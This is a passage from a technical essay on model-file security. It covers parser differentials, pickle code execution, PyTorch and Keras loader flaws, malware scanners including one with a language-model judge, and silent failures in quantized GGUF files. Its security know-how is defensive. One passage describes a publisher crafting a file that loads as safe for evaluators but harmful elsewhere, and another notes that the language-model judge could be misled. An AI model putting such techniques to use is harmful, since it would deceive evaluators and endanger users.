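| Check | Part read with Nokogiri | Part read with REXML | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| assertion against digest | forged assertion that names another user | digest of the forged assertion, which nobody signed | match |
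| block against signature | genuine block | genuine signature | match |

Both checks succeeded, even though the digest in the first row didn't come from the block in the second row. An attacker with just one valid signature from the organization, such as one from an ordinary user's login, could log in as anyone else.

GitHub points out that ruby-saml would have been safe even with two parsers if it had taken the digest from the block whose signature it checked. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.18.0, released in March 2025, but kept both parsers because removing one would have broken compatibility with other programs. In December, GitLab's *Ruby-saml has a SAML authentication bypass due to namespace handling* (2025) reported that an incomplete fix had left versions up to 1.12.4 open to a similar attack.

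Model signatures are indirect in the same way. An OMS signature covers the manifest, and the digests in the manifest cover the files. A verification tool therefore has to take the digests from the exact bytes whose signature it checked. If it read them from another copy of the manifest, or used different JSON parsers for the signature check and the file check, an attacker might be able to pass the first check with one set of digests and the second with another.

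### A signed model with two readings

The OMS tool doesn't parse model files, so it and the loader can't interpret a file differently, as Android's verifier and installer did. But the signature is valid however a program interprets the file. If P₁(b, s) is a harmless model and P₂(b, s) is a harmful one, the publisher has signed both.

Take the four-weight network whose decision depends on its activation function, and suppose that its configuration file names the function twice:

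```
{"activation": "relu", "activation": "silu"}
```

A program that keeps the first value of a duplicate JSON name accepts an input of 1, while one that keeps the last value rejects it. A signature on the whole folder is valid for both programs. The header of a safetensors file is also JSON, so duplicate names matter there too.

An attacker without the publisher's key can't make a signed file ambiguous and still have it pass the check. Adding a second activation function, another ZIP entry or extra bytes at the front changes the digest, so the check fails. This protection depends on the loader using the same files that the tool checked. If a hub delivers the model folder as a ZIP archive, an attacker could make the archive ambiguous without changing the signed files inside it. A user who unpacks the archive once, checks the folder and loads the model from there is still safe. But if one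 program unpacks the archive for the check and a server unpacks it again with a different ZIP reader, the server may load files that nobody checked.

A signature doesn't stop a dishonest publisher from releasing an ambiguous file, because the publisher has the key. The publisher could find out which loader the evaluators use and prepare a file that loads as a safe model in that program but a harmful one in another. The evaluators would report accurate results and the correct digest, which would match the digest of the users' copies. Evaluators can make this deception harder by testing with several loaders and reporting the name and version of each. The publisher also takes a risk, because the signature ties it to the file. Anyone who opens the file with both programs can demonstrate the difference, although the publisher might blame a bug.

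A publisher may also release an ambiguous file by accident, for example if a conversion script writes the same setting twice. If the publisher tests the model with only one loader before signing it, users of another loader may get a different model. The signature check can't detect this, because the files are exactly the ones the publisher released. Some of these mistakes are easy to notice, such as the Kimi K3 template that worked in Transformers but failed in llama.cpp. A model that loads normally but gives slightly worse answers could go unnoticed for much longer. Publishers can reduce the risk by rejecting duplicate and malformed entries before signing, as PyPI does with uploads, and by loading the files in several programs and comparing the resulting tensors and settings.

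## Model files that contain instructions

Two parsers can get different models from the same file when its format is ambiguous. A file in Python's pickle format can produce different models even with a single parser and no ambiguity, because it is a small program whose result depends on the libraries on the machine that loads it. The program can also do unrelated things while it runs, such as deleting files. PyTorch saves models in this format by default. Loading a Keras file can also run code, although the file looks more like plain data.

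### A pickle file as a program

A pickle file consists of instructions, called opcodes, for a simple machine inside Python. The machine keeps its values on a stack, where each new value goes on top. An opcode can add a value, or take values off the top and replace them with a result. At the last opcode, STOP, the machine returns the value on top as the loaded object.

Most opcodes only handle numbers, text and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ones that matter for security, which import a class or function from a Python library, call it, or change an existing object.

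Suppose a library called `toy` defines a class (a template for objects) named `Scaler`, which multiplies its input by a stored factor. Leaving out some optional bookkeeping, Python can save a Scaler with a factor of 3 in 33 bytes. After a two-byte version marker, the file contains these opcodes:

| Opcode | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `toy Scaler` | imports the class | class |
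| EMPTY_TUPLE | adds an empty list of arguments | class, |
| NEWOBJ | calls the class to create an object | object |
| EMPTY_DICT | adds an empty table | object, {} |
| BINUNICODE `factor` | adds a name | object, {}, "factor" |
| BININT1 `3` | adds a number | object, {}, "factor", 3 |
| SETITEM | puts the name and number in the table | object, {"factor": 3} |
| BUILD | sets the object's state from the table | object with factor 3 |
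| STOP | returns the object | |

The file contains the name of the class but not its code. GLOBAL imports whatever has that name on the reader's computer, and the import also runs the library's start-up code. NEWOBJ then runs the code that creates the object. If the class has its own method for restoring a saved state, BUILD runs that method.

Suppose version 2 of `toy` changes the class to divide by the factor. For an input of 6, a user with version 1 gets 18 and a user with version 2 gets 2. Both users have the same 33 bytes and the same valid signature. The library is effectively part of the parser P and the runtime R, because it supplies code for loading and using the object.

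PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* gives an example from NumPy, a numerical library, in which a saved number type loads as one class in versions before 1.25 and as a differently named class in later ones. The difference is harmless in itself, but a user who has approved only the old class can't load the file after upgrading NumPy.

PyTorch's older file formats can store a copy of a class's source code. When PyTorch 2.6.0 loads such a file, it compares the copy with the code on the user's machine and prints a warning if they differ. It then continues with the user's code.

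An attacker can misuse pickle without exploiting a bug in Python, because a pickle file can import and call a function that runs system commands as easily as one that creates a Scaler. The documentation inside PyTorch's loader therefore warns users never to load untrusted data in an unsafe mode.

### How torch.load opens a file

Since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved models as ZIP archives. The model's numbers are in separate files in a `data` folder, and the opcodes in `data.pkl` specify how to arrange those numbers into tensors.

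Since version 2.1, the archive has also recorded the byte order. If the record is missing, the loader defaults to the byte order of the machine it is running on, so an older file from a little-endian machine would load with the wrong numbers on a big-endian one.

A file can also hold more numbers than appear in the loaded model. In an example from PyTorch, a user saves five numbers from a tensor of 999, and the file contains all 999. A publisher who signed that file would also be vouching for the other 994, which it may not have meant to release.

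PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, works out the type of file from its contents. In version 2.6.0 it goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the file is a ZIP archive.
2. If so, it checks whether the archive is in TorchScript, a format that stores a model's code with its weights. It passes TorchScript archives to a separate loader and reads `data.pkl` from the others.
3. If the file isn't a ZIP archive, it tries to open it as a tar archive, which PyTorch used in the past.
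4. If that fails too, it reads the file as plain pickle data, which must begin with a particular number.

The function also has a weights-only mode, which replaces Python's pickle machine with one that can't import new libraries and accepts only names on a fixed list. In version 2.13.0, according to Qin and colleagues, the list consists of number types, a few basic containers, the tensor classes and the functions that rebuild tensors. In this mode, version 2.6.0 rejects TorchScript and tar archives.

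The file with the Scaler would fail at its first opcode, because `toy Scaler` isn't on the list. PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the source code for the restricted machine, explains that users can add classes they consider safe. But the approval applies only to the name `Scaler`, and a later version of `toy` could use that name for different code.

Weights-only mode became the default in PyTorch 2.6. mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change* told other PyTorch developers that ordinary tables of named tensors would still load but complete model objects would not, because loading them requires code for their layers. A user who has only the table needs to get that code elsewhere, and it may be as untrustworthy as a pickle file.

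The default has no effect if a program supplies its own pickle module, and an operator can override it with an environment variable, which is set outside both the program and the model file. One variable forces weights-only mode on every call to `torch.load`, and another turns it off for calls that don't set a mode explicitly. Two servers running the same program and loading the same signed file can therefore differ in whether the file can run code.

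Weights-only mode once had a serious flaw of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that an attacker could run commands on a user's machine even when the user had chosen this mode, and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces a report by Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw. Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's own security page had treated the mode as safe. People who followed that advice had reason to think they could load files from strangers.

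The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. A malicious file could run commands on a computer with the older version but not on one with the newer version, although a signature check would give the same result on both. PyTorch's developers still don't claim that the mode is completely safe. A file can still crash the loader or use up the machine's memory, and the developers can't rule out errors that corrupt memory.

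### Keras and its safe mode

Keras, another popular framework, saves a model as a ZIP archive with the extension `.keras`. The archive holds the weights and a `config.json` that lists the model's layers. Although JSON has no opcodes, the entries in `config.json` name Python classes and functions that the loader imports and calls, much as the pickle machine does with GLOBAL and NEWOBJ.

A Keras model can also include a Lambda layer, which contains any Python function the developer chooses. Keras can save the function's compiled code in the file. Version 2.13 added an option called safe mode, which is meant to stop the loader from running such code.

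In 2025, security researchers reported six previously unknown flaws that allowed a model file to run arbitrary code during loading. Three were in Keras and three were in Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn framework. The six flaws have seven CVE numbers (identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities) because one Keras flaw received two.

The earliest of these vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-1550, arose because Keras barely checked the names in `config.json`. The loader would accept a function from an unrelated Python library as a layer and call it, even in safe mode. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

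This wasn't enough, because some of Keras's internal functions were dangerous too. A file could use one of them to switch off safe mode while the model was loading. The developers responded by accepting only objects designed to be saved and loaded, and by blocking several internal functions by name. PyTorch's weights-only list is easier to check because it permits little beyond tensors.

The last Keras flaw involved HDF5, an older file format that Keras can still load and that may also contain Lambda layers. If a user turned on safe mode for an HDF5 file, the loader ignored the setting without a warning. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary. Keras's developers disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 in version 3.11.3.

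Skops had three similar flaws. Before loading a file, it lists the unfamiliar types in it for the user to approve. But a feature for writing a model's documentation made this check only if the file was a ZIP archive, and otherwise loaded it as ordinary pickle. In the other two flaws, a name other than the one the user approved determined which function would run. The developers fixed all three in versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0.

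| Loader and protection | File type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.6.0, weights-only mode | ZIP checkpoint or plain pickle | loads with the restricted machine |
| PyTorch 2.6.0, weights-only mode | TorchScript or tar archive | stops with an error |
| Keras before 3.11.3, safe mode | `.keras` | restricts Lambda layers |
| Keras before 3.11.3, safe mode | HDF5 | loads without the restriction or a warning |
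| Skops before 0.13.0, documentation feature | ZIP archive | checks the types |
| Skops before 0.13.0, documentation feature | anything else | loads as pickle without a check |

PyTorch's approach is the safest of the three, because a user who gets an error at least knows the protection doesn't cover the file.

Fixes protect only the people who install them. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out, it was the most downloaded version, but the next two most downloaded were released in 2023 and had about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, so the figures don't show how many people were at risk.

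### Labels and users' confidence

The same researchers reviewed the documentation of five model hubs: Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Only Hugging Face described scanning uploaded models for malicious code. PyTorch Hub's loading function downloads a repository and runs its code, with no scan beforehand.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a harmless demonstration of each of the six flaws several weeks after the details became public. Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most severe result. It labeled three of the files "Unsafe" and never finished scanning one. It labeled the other two, both in Skops's format, "Safe" even though none of the scanners supported that format, so the label didn't always mean that a scanner could analyze the file. Hugging Face also labeled Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe".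 Six files are too few to estimate how often the scans fail.

Such labels can affect how cautious people are. In a survey, 53 people who had loaded or shared models rated their comfort with short pieces of loading code on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Loading code | Average comfort | People worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
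| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 |

Safe mode reassured people more than weights-only mode, even though it offered weaker protection. Its name may be partly responsible. The survey also told participants that weights-only mode would require them to get the model's code separately, which could reasonably have worried them. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so the group may not be typical of people who use models.

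### Scanning pickle files

Pickle files remain common despite these risks. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. The most popular file was from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads. Some of these repositories may also offer the weights in safetensors, which the Transformers library loads by default when both formats are available, so not everyone who downloads from them will load the pickle file.

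Most scanners for pickle files look for suspicious names. This causes false alarms because legitimate models use some of the same functions as attackers. Many YOLO models, which detect objects in images, call `getattr`, a function that looks up an attribute of a Python object by name. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the 9,544 files as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21, most of which were YOLO models, and found nothing malicious.

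A strict list of permitted names can block harmless models. PickleBall, a loader that uses such a list, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in an earlier test, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models. Users who encounter these failures may go back to unrestricted loading.

The scanner that Qin and colleagues built, DITTO, considers how a file uses each function:

1. It has the framework's own loader find the pickle data, then takes over before the opcodes run.
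2. It simulates the stack machine. If an opcode would import, call or change something that isn't on PyTorch's weights-only list, DITTO records the operation but doesn't carry it out.
3. It discards steps unrelated to those operations, which reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. It asks a language model whether the remaining steps are consistent with rebuilding a model.

For a YOLO model, the record shows `getattr` fetching the method that runs the detection layer, so the language model can recognize the call as legitimate. For one of the malicious files, the record shows Python's `eval` function running text as code.

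Step 1 is important because scanners and frameworks can disagree about what a file contains. Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Files scanned | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
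| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malicious files the scanner flagged, FP is the number of benign files it flagged, and FN is the number of malicious files it missed. DITTO found all 92 malicious files and raised 20 false alarms over three runs, or about 7 per run.

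ModelScan's score of 0.776, the best of the existing scanners, is based only on the files it could scan. The published rates imply that it scanned 83 of the malicious files and missed 7. If the 9 it couldn't scan were also counted as missed, its score would fall to about 0.74.

But the comparison probably favors DITTO, because 715 of the 1,051 test files came from the study of other scanners' weaknesses that guided its design. Those 715 included files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, files it had wrongly marked as unsafe, and attacks the researchers made themselves. A test on files that nobody had examined while designing DITTO would be more convincing.

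Malicious files are also much rarer in practice than in the test, so false alarms matter more. If nearly all of the 9,544 files from Hugging Face are benign and resemble the test files, PickleScan would wrongly flag about 2,700 of them and DITTO about 67, few enough for a small team to inspect by hand.

DITTO's verdicts also depend heavily on the language model. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files and its F1 fell to 0.830, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms, the language model described the file as harmless but still gave the verdict "likely malicious". Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also be able to mislead the language model, and suggest that people use the recorded steps to check doubtful verdicts.

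DITTO examines the file but not the code of the libraries the file imports. For the file with the Scaler, it would record that the file imports `toy Scaler`, creates an object and sets its factor to 3. This record would be the same whether the code in the reader's copy of `toy` multiplied its input, divided it or deleted files.

### What a signature adds

A signature is especially useful for a file that can run code. When weights-only mode rejects a file, PyTorch's error message includes advice to turn the mode off only for a trusted source. A signature check can confirm the source and makes the publisher accountable for any harmful command among the opcodes.

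Users need to check the signature before they load the file. If the check comes later, as in Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, a pickle file has already run its instructions, which could have tampered with the checking program.

A valid signature is no evidence that the code is safe, because the publisher may have signed a malicious file, knowingly or not. Scanning the file before signing would catch some of these cases.

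The signature also doesn't show that the file will behave the same everywhere, because it doesn't cover the libraries that the opcodes import. If the signed folder listed the required library versions, a user about to load the Scaler with version 2 of `toy` could see that the publisher used version 1. But the pickle machine doesn't read such a list, so the user or the program that starts the model would have to compare the versions before loading.

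## Model files that contain only data

Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX files don't contain Python instructions, so loading one doesn't normally run code the publisher chose. This removes the main danger of pickle files. But much of how the numbers are used still depends on the loader, and two programs can build different models from the same valid file without reporting an error.

"Only data" is a slight exaggeration. A GGUF file can include a chat template, which is a small program, and an ONNX file describes a calculation that may contain loops. Both are far more limited than pickle, because a template produces text and an ONNX graph can use only the operators the runtime provides. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in a parser.

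### A safetensors file built by hand

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) explains that developers can save only numerical information in a safetensors file, so the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else.

A file has three parts: the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the numbers. This complete file holds one two-by-two matrix called `w` and takes up 68 bytes:

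| Position | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | the header is 56 bytes long |
| 8–63 | `{"w":{"dtype":"U8","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,4]}}` and a space | name, number type, shape and position |
| 64–67 | 02 01 03 04 | the four numbers |

The type `U8` means whole numbers from 0 to 255, stored in one byte each. The offsets count from byte 64, where the numbers start, and the second offset is the position just after the last byte. The JSON text has 55 characters, and the space brings the header to 56 bytes, a multiple of eight.

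Hugging Face's own reader, whose source code is on docs.rs, checks a file in five steps:

1. It reads the header's length and rejects anything over 100 million bytes.
2. It parses the JSON.
3. It sorts the tensors by position and requires each to start exactly where the one before it ends, which rules out gaps and overlaps.
4. It works out each tensor's size from its shape and number type, and compares this with the offsets.
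5. It requires the last tensor to end at the end of the file.

The small file passes because its two-by-two array of one-byte numbers takes up four bytes, which matches the offsets, and 8 + 56 + 4 = 68.

### The safetensors audit

In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none of high severity. One, since fixed, was that anyone could add data after the last tensor and the file would remain valid.

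An attacker could therefore append a Keras model, which is a ZIP archive, to a safetensors model. One program would load the Keras model and another would load the safetensors model. To demonstrate the problem, the consultants made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive. Unzipping it produces four safetensors files that are also valid in another format.

Hugging Face's reader now rejects extra data, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes the gap as fixed, but the fix blocks only the simplest method. Someone could still declare an additional tensor at the end of the file and put a ZIP archive in its bytes. The safetensors checks would pass because the header accounts for every byte. ZIP readers generally start at the back of a file, so many would still find the archive.

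Duplicate names are another problem. The header below has two tensors, each listed twice. It shows only their offsets, and assumes that both have the same type and shape:

```
{"a": [0,4], "b": [4,8], "a": [4,8], "b": [0,4]}
```

| JSON parser | Bytes for `a` | Bytes for `b` |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the first entry | 0–3 | 4–7 |
| keeps the last entry | 4–7 | 0–3 |
| rejects duplicates | error | error |

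The first two readings both use every byte exactly once, so the checks for gaps and overlaps would not detect the swap. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first.

They also wrote that Hugging Face's reader rejects duplicates because of serde, the JSON library it uses. This is worth testing for tensor names, because the current source code collects them in a hash map, where serde normally lets a later entry replace an earlier one, and has no test for duplicates.

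The specification and the reader differ on some other points too:

| Feature | Specification | Hugging Face's reader |
|---|---|---|
| duplicate names | forbids them | rejects them, according to the audit |
| gaps, overlaps and extra data | forbids them | rejects them |
| a space before the header's opening brace | forbids it | accepts it |
| unknown fields in a tensor's entry | doesn't mention them | ignores them |
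| tensors with no numbers in them | allows them | accepts them |
| infinity and "not a number" as values | allows them | doesn't check |

The reader contains code that would reject a leading space, but it is disabled, with a note to enable it in version 0.4.0. It was still disabled in version 0.7.0. An independent OCaml reader, in the package *nx*, defines the same error but marks it "reserved for future parity". Later code in *nx* has its own small JSON parser that supports only part of JSON, so an unusual header might load in one reader and fail in the other.

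When the consultants checked the fixes in April 2023, they counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. Hugging Face had to undo its ban on empty tensors because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. The fix for duplicate names was better documentation, which doesn't change how other parsers behave. The specification on docs.rs includes the warning "Not all parsers may respect this." The consultants had also recommended replacing JSON and adding a version number and an identifying marker at the start of the file, but none of these changes has been made.

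According to EleutherAI's summary, the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is consistent with the evidence on the format, though the review took only two person-weeks. The library's conversion script was less safe because it loaded PyTorch files without restrictions, so a malicious pickle file could run its code during conversion to the safer format. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step.

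No later study seems to have compared model-file readers on the scale of the tests of 50 ZIP readers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examined the flaws in Keras and Skops but left safetensors and GGUF to future research.

### The layout of a GGUF file

Mintlify's *gguf format* lists common settings inside a GGUF file, such as the architecture's name, the number of layers and the type of tokenizer. The parts come in this order, according to Mintlify:

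1. the four letters GGUF and a version number
2. the number of tensors and the number of settings
3. the settings, each with a name, a type and a value
4. an entry for each tensor, with its name, dimensions, number type and position
5. the numbers themselves

A signature on a GGUF file therefore covers more of the model's definition than a signature on a safetensors file. However, a GGUF file, like `config.json`, names the architecture but does not contain the code that implements it.

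File readers also differ in how strictly they check the opening letters. The source code on docs.rs for the Rust library *hanzo-ml 0.9.2* accepts them in forward or reverse order. A stricter reader would reject a file that starts with FUGG because it doesn't fit the published layout. Readers also need a rule for repeated settings, as they do for duplicate names in JSON.

The positions in part 4 are relative to the start of the numbers, which falls on a multiple of 32 bytes unless a setting in the file gives another value. If the tensor entries end at byte 1,030 and the file specifies an alignment of 64 bytes, the numbers start at byte 1,088. A reader that ignored the setting would start at byte 1,056 and read every tensor from 32 bytes too early.

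### ONNX graphs and external files

An ONNX file describes the calculation as well as the weights. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* shows a small network as a graph of four operations, beginning with a matrix multiplication and ending with a function that maps the results to values between 0 and 1. The runtime needs code only for each operation, not for the whole architecture.

ONNX stores the graph as a Protocol Buffers message, a binary format from Google made up of numbered fields. Under Google's rules, if a field that should appear once appears twice, the parser keeps the last value if the field holds a simple value and merges the two copies if it holds another message. An ONNX file with two `graph` fields therefore becomes one graph containing the operations of both. A homemade parser that kept only the second field would build a different model. Parsers normally skip or preserve fields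 they don't know, so an older program may miss something that a newer one uses.

A Protocol Buffers message can't exceed two gigabytes, so large models keep their weights in separate files. The graph gives each file's location relative to the model, with an optional starting position and length. In one of mmapped.blog's examples, the matrix `W1` fills the first 262,144 bytes of `weights.bin`, and `W2` fills the next 40,960. If the starting position is missing, the software reads from the start of the file. Deleting the position for `W2` would therefore load the first 40,960 bytes of `W1` in its place, and the size would still be correct.

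A signature on the `.onnx` file alone would not cover weights stored in a separate file such as `weights.bin`. Some tools also replace the weights at loading time. For example, the onnx-safetensors library can load an ONNX graph's tensors from a separate safetensors file (*Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*).

### One matrix in two orders

A file can pass all of these checks and still leave room for different readings. The 68-byte safetensors file holds the numbers 2, 1, 3 and 4 and gives the shape as two by two. A program can fill the matrix one row at a time or one column at a time:

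| Order | First row | Second row | Result for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| by rows | 2, 1 | 3, 4 | (2, 3) |
| by columns | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | (2, 1) |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0) selects its first column. If the model outputs "cat" when the first result is larger and "dog" when the second is larger, the same file produces "dog" in one program and "cat" in the other.

By convention, safetensors stores a tensor's numbers in row-major order, as documented in a source code comment. ONNX uses the same order for external files. The safetensors header has no field for specifying a different order, and if a publisher added one, Hugging Face's reader would ignore it.

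The convention doesn't determine what the rows and columns represent. PyTorch's standard layer uses one row per output, while GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, uses one column per output. Hugging Face's tests for safetensors include a 768 by 2,304 matrix from GPT-2. A program that used this matrix the wrong way round would usually stop because the sizes wouldn't fit. The same layer also has a 768 by 768 matrix, which fits both ways, so using it the wrong way round would give wrong answers without an error.

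An ONNX file includes a graph that specifies how to multiply each matrix, so there is no ambiguity about that step. Safetensors and GGUF files don't include this graph, so the loader's own code has to implement the architecture correctly.

### Names, missing tensors and the order of rows

The loader also determines which tensor goes in which layer. Hugging Face and llama.cpp use different names for the same weights, so conversion needs a list of matching names. *flodl-hf 0.5.2*, on docs.rs, describes a tool that compares a safetensors file with the model a program expects and reports missing tensors, unused tensors and wrong shapes. The tool would not detect an error in the list that swapped two tensors of the same shape.

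A missing tensor may be intentional. Many language models use the same matrix to read tokens at the start and to choose tokens at the end, so saving it twice would waste space. Hugging Face's code, in a copy hosted by GeneNetwork, has an option for discarding duplicates. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) compares GGUF versions of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Some had 434 tensors, and others had 435 because they stored the final matrix separately.

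A loader must therefore determine whether a missing tensor is shared. If it does this incorrectly, it may stop with an error or initialize the layer with random values, as Transformers does when a text generator's checkpoint has no classification layer.

The order of rows within a tensor can also differ between formats. Llama-style models compare tokens by multiplying a list of numbers for the current token, called its query, by a list for another token, called its key. Before this, they rotate pairs of numbers in each list by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some programs pair neighboring numbers. Others pair each number in the first half with one in the second half:

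| Pairing | Pairs, for a list of four | Order in which the file stores rows 0–3 |
|---|---|---|
| neighbors | first and second, third and fourth | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| halves | first and third, second and fourth | 0, 2, 1, 3 |

Each program gives the right result if the file stores the numbers in the order it uses. Suppose a file is meant for neighboring pairs, a query is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the key of the token immediately before it is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the first pair turns by one radian per position, the score is sin(1), or about 0.84. A program that paired the halves would get 0, because it would never mix the first number with the second. With a one-token prompt, both programs would give the same output because there is no other token to compare, so a very short test could miss the mistake.

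The converter from Hugging Face's format to GGUF reorders these rows for Llama-style models. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool that checks whether one model comes from another, had to undo the reordering before comparing files. The tool then gave a compressed GGUF copy of Mistral-7B a similarity score of 0.998 with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

### Absent settings and operator versions

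When a setting is missing, most loaders use a default, which may not suit the model. Patodiya tested GGUF files from Ollama's official library and found that 26 of 305 lacked a setting for the pre-tokenizer, the rule for dividing text into pieces before the tokenizer looks up tokens. The developers of llama.cpp, on which Ollama is built, had warned in 2024 that their default was wrong in almost all such cases.

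Twelve of the 26 files were versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, a small model for writing code. The default changed 6% to 8% of the tokens in their prompts, mostly in indentation and spacing. All 12 did badly on Python problems, even without compression, and many of their answers had faulty indentation. But the other 14 files also lacked the setting and worked, so Patodiya didn't attribute the failures to the default.

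The evidence about a missing chat template is stronger. Two GGUF files of the larger deepseek-coder-6.7B, from a volunteer on Hugging Face, had no template, so Ollama used a generic one. The models solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming problems with it, while the same weights solved 98 and 101 with the template the model was designed for.

ONNX files avoid one source of disagreement by recording the version of the operator set they use, because the meaning of an operation can change between versions. Softmax, which turns numbers into positive values that add up to 1, changed in version 13. For a tensor with dimensions 1, 2 and 2 that contains four equal numbers, softmax with default options gives 0.25 for each number under version 12, which treats all four as one group, and 0.5 under version 13, which works along the last dimension in groups of two.

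A runtime that follows the recorded version will give the intended result. Safetensors has no field for the version of the code that implements an architecture, so a library update can change that code unnoticed.

### Official files that load but don't work

Patodiya measured how often official files fail without any visible error. She tested all 305 Ollama downloads of at most 8 GB whose models came from one of 15 product lines and could write code and follow instructions. She also tested 22 popular GGUF files from volunteers on Hugging Face, for a total of 327.

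Patodiya first tested each model on 15 short Python problems that healthy versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved. A file was considered suspect if it solved at most two while a high-precision version of the same model solved at least eight. Patodiya then tested the suspect files on the full set of 164 problems and called a file non-functional if it solved fewer than 10% of them.

Seven official files, or 2.3%, were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 problems, and the seventh solved six. The seven files belonged to three of the 35 model variants tested, and all used low-precision quantization, which stores each weight in roughly two or three bits.

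| Model | Quantization level | Problems solved by the official file | Best calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q2_K | 0 | 113 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q3_K_S | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q3_K_M | 0 | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | q3_K_L | 0 | 86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | q2_K | 0 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | q2_K | 0 | no full test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | q3_K_S | 6 | no full test |

These files all produced text at normal speed, some of it fluent, and none crashed or refused to answer. When prompted for a function to measure the length of a text, one Qwen file produced an introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code.

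The first version of the study attributed the failures to defective conversion, because copies from another distributor worked. Patodiya later rebuilt five of the files, but not the Llama pair, from the original weights and found that those five had been converted correctly. The four Qwen files matched her rebuilds in all 434 tensors, and the Phi file matched once she used an older choice of precision for 32 of its tensors.

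The recipe lacked calibration, in which the converter uses sample text to find where rounding errors matter most. When Patodiya added this step to the Qwen model and changed nothing else, the score rose from 0 to between 106 and 113 at the lowest precision, and to between 76 and 89 at q3_K_M. The 125 in the table came from Qwen's own file, which also stores the final matrix separately, so calibration may not explain all of the difference. For Phi, a newer precision mix accounted for 21 of the 37 problems solved, and calibration added the rest.

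The recipe alone doesn't predict failure either. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B went through the same uncalibrated process and still solved at least 13 of the 15 short problems. Each combination of model and recipe therefore needs its own test. Testing took about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card.

The 2.3% figure applies only to Python programming and to fairly small files from one library. It also leaves out the deepseek-coder-1.3B files, which did badly at every precision and so had no working version for comparison. Patodiya used more problems to retest 66 files that had passed the short test, and found none that were non-functional. The short test could still have missed failures among the 223 files this sample represented, for which her statistical upper limit was 22.

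All seven files would have passed a signature check if Ollama had signed them, and five would also have passed a comparison with a rebuild from the original weights. Data-only formats greatly reduce the risk that loading a model will run an attacker's code, but part of the model's definition remains in the loader. To know what users will get, a publisher has to run the finished file in the programs they use, with the same template and settings.

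## Converted and quantized copies of a signed model

A developer who signs an open language model normally signs the full-precision weights, but many people instead run a smaller GGUF copy that somebody else made. The weights of Qwen3-8B, for example, take up 16.4 GB, which is more memory than many laptops and consumer graphics cards have. Storing each weight in about 4.5 bits instead of 16 reduces the total to less than 5 GB.

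The most popular way of making these copies is one of the k-quants, a family of methods that adjust the rounding to suit each model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, counted more than 70,000 shared k-quant models and over 100 million downloads. The conversion takes some computing power, so one person generally does it and uploads the results for everyone else, but the developer's signature doesn't cover these copies.

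### Quantizing four weights

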